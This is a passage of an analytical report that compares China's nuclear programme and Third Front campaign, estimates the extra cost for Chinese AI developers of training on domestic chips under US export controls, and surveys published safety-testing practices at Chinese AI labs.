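China made this commitment during the famine of 1959 to 1961, which followed the Great Leap Forward, a failed campaign to industrialize quickly. Its leaders feared attack by the United States and resented their dependence on Moscow. They named the bomb project "596" after the year and month Khrushchev broke his promise. Mao had also told military leaders in 1958 that other countries thought a nation without the bomb counted for nothing.

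China did not try to match the superpowers. According to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026), Mao kept the arsenal small because the gap looked impossible to close, and compared an arms race to a beggar competing with a king over treasures. His choice resembles that of a laggard in race models that is too far behind to win and settles for less, though a few weapons that could survive an attack might still deter one.

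The programme took scarce people as well as money. In July 1961, the Central Committee moved 86 senior scientific and technical staff and 92 managers and officials from other organizations to the nuclear ministry, according to the Wilson Center's translation of a *Chinese Communist Party Central Committee Decision* (1961). The coal ministry lost a skilled team of shaft diggers, and the electric power ministry lost a technical school. Other factories had to put the nuclear ministry's orders first.

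The Central Committee also approved a new bureau for radiation health, transferred about 50 doctors and medical researchers to the programme, assigned a Beijing hospital to treat its patients, and gave it a large sanatorium. China thus assigned skilled people to safety when it could hardly spare them. But hospitals and sanatoriums mostly help people who are already ill, and the nuclear ministry had a practical reason to look after specialists it could not replace.

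### What the bomb cost

*What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (Barnett, 1966), written by an American army officer, gives one of the few itemized estimates of the programme's cost. Barnett listed the facilities a bomb programme would need and priced them at what similar American facilities cost. The estimated total for 1957 to 1964 was $2.5 billion, with spending reaching $470 million a year by the end. The programme took about 0.7 percent of China's national income over those years, and about 1.1 percent in 1964, based on the income figures Barnett cites.

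These figures are very uncertain. Other estimates that Barnett collected ranged from $250 million to a possible $6.8 billion, or from less than 0.1 percent to 2 percent of output. Barnett also had to guess which plants existed, and found no way to allow for the extra burden of goods China had to buy with scarce foreign currency. As with Britain's bomb, the total does not measure the self-reliance premium.

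Barnett also calculated that China could instead have spent about $2.5 billion on 38 fertilizer plants like one that India had recently bought. They would have made about 14 million tons a year, more than four times what China produced in 1964. Giving up this fertilizer was a large sacrifice for a country that had just failed to feed itself, though the plants would not have prevented the famine. China spent much of the money after the famine, and the plants would have taken time to build.

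### Zhou Enlai's commission

In November 1962 the Communist Party put the programme under a Central Special Commission, made up of Premier Zhou Enlai, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. A ministry that did not want to give up a factory or engineers had nobody useful to appeal to, because the people who could overrule the commission had created it. The members could also settle a dispute between ministries in one meeting.

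Zhou closely supervised the preparations for the first test. According to ThePrint, the commission set up a command department in April 1964 under Zhang Aiping, a general who reported directly to Zhou. That August, Zhang and a vice-minister ran a trial of every component that the real test would use. Zhou had Zhang report the results over a special telephone line from the test site to Zhou's office, and called the commission's next meeting only after the trials had succeeded.

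In his *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), sent five days before the test, Zhou told other leaders that commanders at the site would choose a time between October 15 and 20 according to the local weather. Weather affects where fallout goes and how well instruments work. Zhou also made named officials responsible for checking air defences and for moving documents and equipment to safety. China exploded the bomb on October 16, two weeks after the fifteenth anniversary of the People's Republic, which suggests that its leaders did not rush the test to meet a symbolic date.

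These checks made the bomb more likely to work and an accident less likely. China had little fissile material, so a failed test would have wasted a scarce supply as well as being humiliating. Reliability and safety could still conflict if the most useful test was also a dangerous one.

### A live warhead over populated land

On October 27, 1966, China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated parts of its own territory. The warhead exploded as planned. Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, rejects a story that Red Guards, the young militants of Mao's Cultural Revolution, had launched the missile without permission. A meeting chaired by Zhou approved the test on March 11, 1966, months before the Cultural Revolution began, and Mao also authorized it.

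The leaders took several precautions:

- Before the March meeting, the main technical institutes presented evidence to military leaders on whether the test could succeed.
- Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had worked in the United States, certified that it was technically feasible.
- General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, supervised the test.
- Crews first flew the missile with warheads that contained no nuclear material.
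- Managers at the plant that stored the warheads asked Zhou to stop Red Guards from seizing the train that would carry them. Nie also obtained an order from Zhou against political rallies and denunciations inside the nuclear complex.

The leaders still knew the test might end in disaster. At the end of the March meeting, Zhou said that if the worst happened, it would be a crime against the Chinese people. A Chinese history quoted by Kulacki says the participants left quietly, without applause.

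Chinese officials accepted the danger mainly because they did not think they had a usable weapon. A Chinese bomber had dropped a nuclear bomb in May 1965, but American or Soviet fighters could easily have shot such an aircraft down. A missile would be much harder to stop. According to Our China Story, officials also believed that ground tests could not fully reproduce the conditions of flight. The United States had fired a nuclear missile over the Pacific Ocean, but China could not do so at the time.

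China could still have avoided the test by continuing to test missiles and warheads separately and accepting some doubt about whether they would work together. An enemy might have shared that doubt, but relying on it would have been very risky. China's leaders judged that the extra certainty was worth the danger to people under the flight path, who had no say in the decision.

Isolation contributed to that judgement, since China had lost its protector and could not buy modern bombers. But the Soviet Union, which had more advanced industry and did not depend on an ally for its defence, had also fired a missile with a live warhead over its own territory in February 1956. Fear of attack and the lack of an ocean test range may therefore explain the Chinese test better than the Soviet withdrawal does.

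The commission's checks reduced the chance of failure once leaders had decided to go ahead. They did less to restrain that decision, because the leaders who judged the risk also wanted the missile. No one can say how likely a disaster was. Kulacki notes that Chinese histories of the programme draw on archives that independent scholars cannot examine.

### The Third Front

The Third Front was a far larger attempt at self-reliance. Starting in 1964, China built factories, mines, power stations and railways in remote inland regions so it could keep fighting if it lost its coastal cities. Planners had intended the next five-year plan to provide more food, clothing and everyday goods, but they changed it after the United States began bombing North Vietnam in August 1964 and Soviet troops took up positions in Mongolia, about 500 kilometres from Beijing.

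The Third Front received nearly 40 percent of China's construction budget between 1964 and 1980, according to *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China* (Meyskens, 2015). *Afterlives of the Third Front* (2024) gives the same share and attributes the figure to the economist Barry Naughton. Some of this money would have gone inland anyway. According to *China's security fears and the Cold War economy* (Batson, 2020), the provinces involved received at most 30 percent of national investment before and after the campaign, and around 50 percent during it. The campaign therefore redirected about a fifth of the country's investment.

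If investment was a fifth of China's output, that diversion came to about 4 percent of output a year, several times Barnett's estimate for the bomb. Only a small part of the money went directly into weapons. Naughton's *The Third Front* cites a figure of 11 percent of state investment for armaments production at its height, between 1969 and 1971. Most of the rest of the campaign duplicated ordinary industry in places chosen because they were hard to bomb.

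Planners went to extremes to protect plants from bombing. They wanted them dispersed, hidden, close to mountains and, where necessary, in caves. Fan and Zou (2017), in *Industrialization from Scratch*, report that officials rejected one site for a vehicle factory because its valleys were not steep enough. A bearing factory was built where the water was contaminated, so trucks had to bring in drinking water for years.

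Naughton's 1988 study concluded that the Third Front campaign harmed China's economic development more than the disorder of the Cultural Revolution. In a later essay, *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years*, Naughton recalls reading a Chinese economist's lament in 1982 that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the campaign. That figure was a passing remark rather than a calculation, but the examples of waste are specific. Many plants produced nothing, and others assembled tiny batches almost by hand. In 1985 the Jiuquan steelworks made 620,000 tons of pig iron but only 5,900 tons of steel.

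The campaign also used some of China's best people and machines, and Naughton argues that figures for staff and machinery therefore understate its cost. The most skilled workers at the country's main vehicle factory, for example, competed to join the new one in the mountains of Hubei. The new factory was spread over several valleys and made very few trucks there, and the enterprise eventually moved to the city of Wuhan.

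### Building before the survey was finished

Between 1969 and 1972, the Party promoted a policy called the Three Simultaneities, which called for engineers to survey the ground, design a structure and build it at the same time, instead of in the usual order. Meyskens found that workers sometimes built structures before surveyors knew whether the ground could hold them, or before designs existed.

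Many engineers thought this was a mistake and asked for more time because machines and materials had not arrived. Managers, usually military representatives, often responded by accusing them of worshipping foreign technology and underestimating the masses, and by setting an even shorter deadline.

Shortages lowered the quality of construction. Some crews used dirt and straw in place of cement, or timber in place of iron and steel, and officials praised them for self-reliance. The railway between Xiangfan and Chongqing opened in 1973, but it needed repairs and was not fully usable until 1979. Two other major lines had similar problems.

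The lack of machinery harmed workers' health. About 5.5 million people built the railways, more than 80 percent of them from rural militias. They moved rock with hand tools, breathed poor air in tunnels and often caught dysentery from dirty water. The most common causes of death and injury were badly managed explosions, collapsing tunnels, falling rocks, road accidents and falls from cliffs.

Meyskens lists 5,709 deaths on ten railway lines. The true total was probably much higher, because the figures mostly cover the army's Railway Corps and leave out nearly all militia workers. The line from Chengdu to Kunming was the worst, with 2,100 deaths over 1,100 kilometres. Naughton adds that builders had to redo many sections because of design errors, and that China later abandoned about a quarter of the original route.

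The Three Simultaneities cannot explain all these deaths, because crews did most of the work on the Chengdu–Kunming line before that policy began. Terrain also mattered. Bridges and tunnels made up 40 percent of the route, compared with 16 percent of the Guiyang–Kunming line, which was built partly in the same years and had about half as many recorded deaths per kilometre. The state still bears responsibility, because it chose to build in the mountains and to use people where it lacked machines.

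### Was it all wasted?

Later research has found lasting benefits in the places that received factories. Such benefits are hard to measure because governments often invest where they expect growth, which makes the investment look more successful than it was. Fan and Zou avoided much of this problem because planners had picked sites for military reasons. They compared districts whose economies were similar before the campaign, accounting for ruggedness and distance from a railway. They also used the timing of railway construction, since districts connected slightly too late received little investment.

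Both methods gave similar results. Where Third Front plants employed an extra 1 percent of a district's workers in 1985, private manufacturers employed about 2.1 percent more of its workers in 2004. Private firms there were also about 10 percent more productive, and manufacturing wages were about 3 percent higher. New firms could hire trained workers and buy from or sell to the older plants.

These gains do not show that the campaign was good for China as a whole. The inland regions were less productive than the coast, and the benefits were no larger in the poorest districts than in better-off ones. The same investment would probably have done more in a richer region. *Industrialization from scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2021), the published version of the study, concludes that the campaign reduced regional inequality but probably made the economy less efficient overall.

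Meyskens defends the railways by pointing out that China laid more than 8,000 kilometres of new track and that rail freight in western China had quadrupled by 1980. The government built the railways for defence rather than growth, so lost growth does not prove that they failed. Like insurance, a reserve can be worth having even if a country never needs it.

But the Third Front railways could help in an invasion only if they were already running. China had finished only one major line before 1970, and more than half were not in operation until after 1973. If the Soviet Union had invaded in 1969, when fighting broke out on the border, most of the network would have been of little use. Haste may have produced a railway sooner, but the railway was not reliable.

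### Why one programme was careful and the other was not

China was poor and isolated during both the bomb programme and the Third Front, and it undertook both in response to fear of attack. Neither poverty nor the loss of foreign help can therefore explain by itself why the bomb programme tested its components repeatedly while the Third Front built bridges without finished designs. A lack of talent does not fully explain the difference either, because the Third Front also had skilled and committed workers.

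Size is a better explanation for the difference between the nuclear programme and the Third Front. A few leaders could follow the preparations for one nuclear test in detail. The Third Front had more than 1,000 industrial projects, and a committee that examined one every day would have needed almost three years to get through them. Priority also meant less when so many projects had it. The nuclear ministry could take a team from the coal ministry, but thousands of railway crews could not all get cement first.

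Failure was also easier to see in the bomb programme than in railway construction. If the device did not explode, Zhou would know within seconds and could ask who had approved each part. A railway manager could announce that a line was open and leave the repairs to someone else. When leaders reward early completion, managers will declare projects complete early, and poor work may not be discovered until years later.

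How leaders treated bad news probably mattered most. Zhou wanted test results directly from the site, and the institutes could discuss whether a launch was feasible before he approved it. Railway engineers who raised doubts faced political accusations. China's nuclear specialists, like the Soviet army's factory inspectors, served a customer who needed the product to work. The railway managers mainly had to show that they were obeying an urgent campaign.

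*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* also credits the Party's Central Committee and the army with protecting the nuclear programme from Mao's interference. This fits Zhou's orders to keep Red Guard politics out of the nuclear complex. It is harder to prove that Mao's involvement ruined the Third Front, because other national leaders supported that project too. Mao approved the 1966 missile test, so his involvement did not always prevent careful preparation.

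The difference between the nuclear programme and the Third Front may be smaller than it looks. Official histories celebrate the nuclear programme and its archives remain closed, so accidents and illnesses could be missing from the record. Scholars know more about the Third Front's failures because Chinese economists began to criticize it around 1980 and Meyskens could interview workers and use local archives. Even if the nuclear programme was as careful as its histories claim, most of that care went into making the weapons work, and its leaders still chose to fly a nuclear weapon over inhabited parts of China.

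## What it costs China's AI developers to use domestic chips

China's AI developers have lost less foreign help than its bomb designers, who lost nearly all of it in 1960. The developers can still use Nvidia chips they bought earlier or rent newer ones abroad, and they can also buy domestic chips. Their extra cost depends on which of these options they use and for what kind of work.

Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, divides AI work into pre-training, post-training and inference. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data, which takes the most compute. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and handle particular tasks. Inference is running the finished model. Pre-training is the hardest to move to new chips because thousands of them have to work on one calculation for weeks.

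### The controls since 2022

American controls have tightened overall, though with gaps and reversals:

- After the first restrictions in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, which matched the restricted H100 in performance, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025).
- In October 2023, the United States banned the H800 as well. Nvidia could still sell the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed.
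- In December 2024, the controls reached high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. News of the plan had leaked in July, so Chinese buyers had months to stockpile.
- In January 2025, a new rule made chip factories check their customers more carefully. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei. That month Washington also put affiliates of the developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, on a trade blacklist.
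- In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had announced in January.
- In August 2026, Nvidia's H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent under looser rules.
- On November 19, 2026, the United States extended the controls to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

The Commerce Department bureau that issued the November rule said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule applies once a data centre supplies Chinese customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer needs to pre-train a leading model.

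Spreading the work over several sites may not help, because the rule counts linked data centres together. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

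### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei's Ascend 910C is the domestic chip with the best public record in training. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for Ascend, gives a peak speed of about 353 trillion operations per second per chip. A 910C card contains two dies that software treats as separate devices, so this figure is probably for one die, and a card would reach about 706 trillion. Nvidia's H100 reaches 989 trillion and its newer B200 about 2,250 trillion. Engineers in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100".

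The 910C is fast at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in an AI model, but weaker at simpler calculations on individual numbers and at moving data to and from memory. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report from state-owned China Telecom, describes how engineers changed their model to suit the chip. They replaced a 60-layer design with one of 45 wider layers, so the chip spent more of its time on the large multiplications and training ran about 10 percent faster.

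Software is a bigger obstacle than speed. Developers have spent years writing and correcting programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, while Huawei's equivalent is younger. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of a DeepSeek model on a machine with 16 Huawei Ascend devices, including one version that scored the safety and values of other models' answers. The deployments needed twelve changes to the supplier's source code. The service also sometimes stopped under heavy use, and some features that would have made it faster had to stay off because they produced errors.

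Some faults did not stop the machine. One silently corrupted the model's output when Yu split the model into two stages across the devices. Such errors take more work to fix than crashes because engineers have to notice them first. Yu's study covers one machine and does not measure how long the same work would have taken on Nvidia's chips.

Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that domestic chips had more than half of the Chinese market by July 2026. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report that about 2 million AI accelerators for data centres shipped in China in the first half of the year. If Li's share refers to units, more than a million of those were domestic. But many domestic chips suit only inference, and different makers' chips need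 different software, so a developer cannot simply combine them for one training run.

### Linking thousands of weaker chips

A developer can compensate for weak chips by using more of them. Matching the peak speed of 8,192 Nvidia B200s would take about 26,000 Ascend 910C cards. But chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and they sit idle if the connections between them are slow. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by a research institute in Shenzhen, found that communication took up 52 percent of the processing time in one profile of a large DeepSeek model on Ascend chips.

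Huawei's answer is the SuperPoD, a group of chips with very fast links between them. Links between SuperPoDs are slower, so China Telecom's engineers spread a full copy of the model across the chips in each SuperPoD. This kept the most frequent exchanges inside each SuperPoD, and only combined results travelled between them. This and two other software changes cut the time for one training step on 1,024 devices from 36.4 to 24.5 seconds.

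In July 2026, Huawei showed the Atlas 950, which links up to 8,192 of its newer Ascend 950 chips so they work more like one computer. It fills 160 cabinets, and Huawei scheduled the full version for the last quarter of 2026. Graylin and colleagues call this approach expensive but workable for training. It helps less with inference, where the cost of each answer depends heavily on each chip's efficiency. Graylin and colleagues expect the first users to be Huawei, state-backed companies and laboratories that need fully domestic equipment, rather than independent developers with reliable access to Nvidia chips.

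Large clusters also lose more speed to small delays, which are harder to notice on small clusters. *TeleChat to Xing4* reports that reserving particular processor cores for training raised speed by 1 to 2 percent with 512 accelerators and by 5 to 10 percent with 8,192. A developer has to find and fix such losses on the full cluster, where an hour of testing ties up thousands of accelerators.

### From running models to training them

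Huawei reported in May 2025 that it had trained a large model on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips, although DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascend that year. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) gives a utilization of 30 percent, which is the share of the chips' peak speed that went into useful work on the model. Huawei's engineers knew the chips far better than DeepSeek's did, which suggests that part of the extra cost of using domestic chips comes from learning how to use them.

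Two companies outside Huawei have since reported pre-training large models on domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of about 50,000 domestic chips, finishing in June 2026. According to *LongCat-2.0*, the description Meituan published with the model, the run never had to return to an earlier saved version. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan did not name the chipmaker and that the model trailed Google's and OpenAI's on several tests. The xyzlabs newsletter article *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says observers widely infer that the chips were similar to Huawei's 910C.

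China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Ascend 910C accelerators and released it in early December 2026. The model has 285 billion parameters, compared with LongCat's 1.6 trillion. According to Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology outlet, it tied for third in a Chinese test of how well models carry out tasks, but the models at the top were lighter "Flash" versions from DeepSeek and Zhipu rather than those companies' strongest.

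Other developers are also moving to domestic chips, though fewer details are public. ByteDance says it has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, according to Chi and Xu. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported in a November headline that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on chips from T-Head, its chip business. Graylin and colleagues report that Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but a version adapted for those chips is weaker evidence than a flagship model that had no Nvidia counterpart.

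Post-training on domestic chips has also advanced. In June 2026, a group that included Huawei and the Shenzhen institute announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, on at least 1,000 Huawei chips (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). An outside team adapted a finished model, so the result does not show that DeepSeek had solved its own earlier problem. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that the chips reached only 11.67 percent utilization with published settings, and that extensive changes raised this to 34.22 percent. The first team to try such a job might therefore need almost three times as many chip-hours as a later one.

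Domestic chips already work at commercial scale for inference. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reports that Zhipu ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 100,000 domestic chips before its official release, processing 62 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). All of China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, so the trial equaled roughly three hours of national use. On December 1, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Ascend. Chi and Xu report that one card brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour in revenue, before costs, at off-peak prices. A card earns that much only while customers keep it busy.

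MiniMax's experience shows that running a model on domestic chips does not end the compute shortage. On December 6, 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model, which can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, 50 points out of 100 and said that limited compute had been the biggest constraint in building it. A founder has reasons to blame a model's weaknesses on a chip shortage, but Yan's remark is more credible because he was criticizing a product his company had just launched. The remark does not show how much of the constraint came from export controls and how much from a lack of money.

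### The cost of one training run

LongCat-2.0 makes a useful example because Meituan published its size. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and learned from more than 35 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so the run needed about:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, based on renting Nvidia H800s for $2 per chip-hour. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about a third as much computation as LongCat's run. At the same efficiency and rental price, a run the size of LongCat's would take 8.6 million H800-hours and cost $17 million.

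The table below shows the estimated cost of the same run on Ascend 910C cards, which peak at 706 trillion operations per second. The middle case uses the utilization from *Pangu Ultra MoE*, and the low case uses the figure from *SLAI T-Rex*, although that figure comes from post-training. The high case represents a less experienced team. The hourly prices are assumptions, and so is the cost of the engineers, who spend six months adapting the model at $100,000 a year each.

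| Case | Utilization | Card-hours | Price per card-hour | Engineers | Total cost | Compared with H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 34% | 11.7 million | $1.50 | 25 | $19 million | 1.1 times |
| Middle | 30% | 13.2 million | $2.00 | 50 | $29 million | 1.7 times |
| High | 20% | 19.8 million | $2.50 | 200 | $60 million | 3.5 times |

The premium for one run therefore ranges from about 10 percent to 250 percent, with a middle estimate of 70 percent, or $12 million. The rental price matters most at the low end, while poor utilization and engineers' time matter more at the high end. If a developer could rent Ascend cards for about $1.10 an hour, the middle case would cost no more than using H800s.

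Meituan says the run took "millions of accelerator-days", which points towards the high end. If that means two million, and Meituan counted each die as an accelerator, the run took 24 million card-hours, more than in the high case. The total may include work that the simple formula leaves out, and the chips may not have been 910Cs. Another copy of Meituan's description has "accelerator-hours" instead, which is less plausible for this type of chip because finishing in under 10 million card-hours would require more than 40 percent utilization.

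Electricity adds little to the cost. If each card drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the middle case would use about 20 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1.6 million at 8 cents each. Less efficient chips are therefore a greater problem for a data centre with a limited power supply than for the developer's budget.

The comparison with H800s probably understates the premium, because a developer with unrestricted access to Nvidia's products would now buy newer chips. If those chips halved the cost of the work, the middle case would cost 3.4 times as much as using them. The estimate also covers only a successful final run. Developers run many smaller experiments first, and a failed attempt at full scale could cost as much as a successful one.

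Cards used for training also cannot serve customers. At DeepSeek's reported revenue of $17.60 per card-hour, the 13.2 million card-hours in the middle case could have brought in more than $230 million. No developer could sell that much extra capacity without lowering its prices, but the lost revenue might still lead a company with too few chips to delay a training run it could easily afford.

### Who pays

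Even a company that loses money can afford a $12 million premium on one run. According to Epoch AI's figures, Zhipu's revenue covered less than a tenth of its expenses in the first half of 2025, and outside funding covered the rest. Zhipu and MiniMax both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so public investors now fund part of their losses.

A premium on all of a company's work would be much harder to absorb. If half of Zhipu's computing in those six months had moved to chips that cost 70 percent more for the same result, its computing bill would have risen by $67 million, nearly as much as it spent on staff. Safety work uses both compute and staff, so splitting expenses into those two categories does not show how much Zhipu or MiniMax spends on safety.

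Richer companies can cover these costs with money from their other businesses, such as Meituan's delivery service and the large consumer platforms of ByteDance and Alibaba. The state bears much of the cost at China Telecom because it is the main owner. DeepSeek has no conventional business model, according to Graylin and colleagues, and its value rests partly on the expectation that the state will support it. Local governments also give developers office space and limited amounts of compute.

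Huawei may also pay part of the extra cost. It sent engineers to help DeepSeek, and every problem they solve makes Ascend more attractive to later customers. This kind of support can be hard to see in a developer's accounts, which would show only a low rental price while the state or the chipmaker took the loss.

Some developers are considering a larger investment in custom chips to lower their costs later. *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models* (Chen and Cao, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has been hiring chip designers and that Zhipu was in early talks about processors made for its models. DeepSeek's planned chip is for inference, so it would not directly reduce the cost of pre-training. American companies such as Google also design their own chips, so export controls are not the only reason to develop them.

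### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

The companies nearest the frontier have avoided much of the extra cost of domestic chips by training outside China. Graylin and colleagues found that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the B200 and which developers used through partners abroad. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, has allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. Graylin and colleagues expected Moonshot and Alibaba to move inference and smaller training jobs to Ascend first, and to keep pre-training on Nvidia chips unless the Atlas 950 proved reliable or access to Nvidia chips became too risky.

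The November 2026 rule makes that access riskier. Data centres that cannot get a licence by February may have to turn Chinese customers away, and those that get one may charge more. The premium could therefore rise quickly for companies that have never trained a large model on domestic chips, while China Telecom and Meituan have already covered much of the cost of learning to do this. The rule might have less effect if enforcement is weak or officials approve many licences.

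Nvidia expects little from the Chinese market. Chen writes in the Global Times that the company forecast $130 billion in revenue for the quarter after its November results without assuming any data-centre sales to China.

### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

More efficient methods also lower the premium in dollars. If a developer learns to train the same model with half the compute, the extra cost in the middle case falls from $12 million to about $7 million. The drop is less than half because the developer still has to pay the engineers. People have long disagreed about whether export controls lead to such discoveries.

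Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may speed up the progress they were meant to slow. Chinese engineers have had to find better methods because they could not simply add more hardware, while American companies with plenty of chips have less reason to use them carefully. On this view, once China makes advanced chips of its own, it will have both the hardware and the methods.

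RAND replies that AI developers everywhere are becoming more efficient. Over 12 years, better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, and for most of that time there were no export controls. Companies with more chips can adopt the same discoveries, gain more from them, and run more experiments to find the next one. If scarcity were an advantage, RAND argues, small companies with little compute would lead the industry. DeepSeek was also less short of chips than it seemed. It had 10,000 Nvidia A100s from before the controls and trained V3 on H800s, which were as fast as the chips the controls were meant to block.

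RAND's point about small companies is weaker than it looks, because small companies lack money, staff and data as well as chips. Brookings wrote within days of DeepSeek's success and could not compare the result with what the same engineers would have done with more chips. DeepSeek's founder has called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint, so DeepSeek evidently did not regard the chip shortage as an advantage.

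Developers have since given both sides more evidence. Yan said that MiniMax had raised M4's "overall efficiency" 55-fold in two months, partly by having the model use only about 0.2 percent of its data in a calculation. The company had a strong reason to do this, and the method could save compute on any chip. But "overall efficiency" can mean many things, and such a large, fast gain suggests that the starting point was poor. Yan thought a lack of compute was still holding the model back.

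Much of the other work only brings a Chinese developer back to about where it would have started with Nvidia chips. *SLAI T-Rex* reports nearly tripling utilization to 34 percent, about what DeepSeek's V3 run achieved on Nvidia H800s by the same measure. China Telecom's wider layers and its arrangement of data within each SuperPoD suit Huawei's hardware and may bring smaller gains on other chips.

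The long-term effect depends on whether developers have to repeat this work. A Chinese government research academy cited by Chen found that moving models between computing platforms remained costly because chipmakers' systems were relatively closed. But Chi and Xu report that FlagOS, a shared software system, can adapt new models to 12 kinds of chip within a day. If such tools also work for large training runs, the engineering part of the premium will shrink with each model. The chips would still be slower, and Graylin and colleagues cite congressional projections that China will not match the H200 until 2028.

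## Safety testing and model release at Chinese AI developers

The Chinese developers who claimed that scarce compute leads laboratories to cut corners on safety also argued that Washington would let China have more chips if it really cared about safety. They told Graylin and colleagues this in Shanghai in July 2026. They had a reason to argue it, since Chinese contacts there most often asked for the United States to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, and Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for this.

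Chip shortages could still be reducing safety testing at Chinese AI developers. The best evidence would be company records showing that managers cancelled a safety test to free chips for customers. Outsiders could instead look for a company that tested less after losing chips and more after gaining some, while a similar company with a steady supply did not change its testing.

### Grades from an outside panel

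The broadest comparison of companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit publishes twice a year. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence available by June 3, 2026. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and those in two of the six areas.

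| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | No |
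| xAI (US) | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F | No |

All three Chinese companies received failing grades for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders before release. Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms, scoring higher than Meta. The current harms grade relies partly on benchmarks that outsiders can run, while the risk assessment grade depends heavily on what a company chooses to publish. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

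Missing survey replies probably explain little of the difference. Z.ai answered the institute's 35 questions and Alibaba did not, but their scores are almost identical. Some of the indicators are also debatable measures of safety. For example, one is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and a careful company might reasonably decline to endorse it.

Chinese companies publish very few safety test results for their AI models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It looked for safety results for specific models, in sources such as model cards, which describe a new model and its tests. It found results for 31 models, only nine of which had them by the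 day of release. The count probably includes many small variants of the same main models, so the share of flagship models with published results may be higher. Companies could also have run tests without publishing the results.

Failing to publish safety plans is harder to excuse when a developer has promised to do so. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers from several countries promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

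### Political content and catastrophic risks

The tests that Chinese regulators require mainly cover forbidden content, so a chatbot that refuses every question about the Communist Party's history might still explain how to break into a hospital's network.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, does much of the official testing. In July 2025 it published safety ratings for 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". The tests examined models that write computer code, so they are relevant to cyberattacks. But CAICT anonymizes most of its results, and the group included no foreign models, so the ratings can't show whether Chinese models are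 riskier than others.

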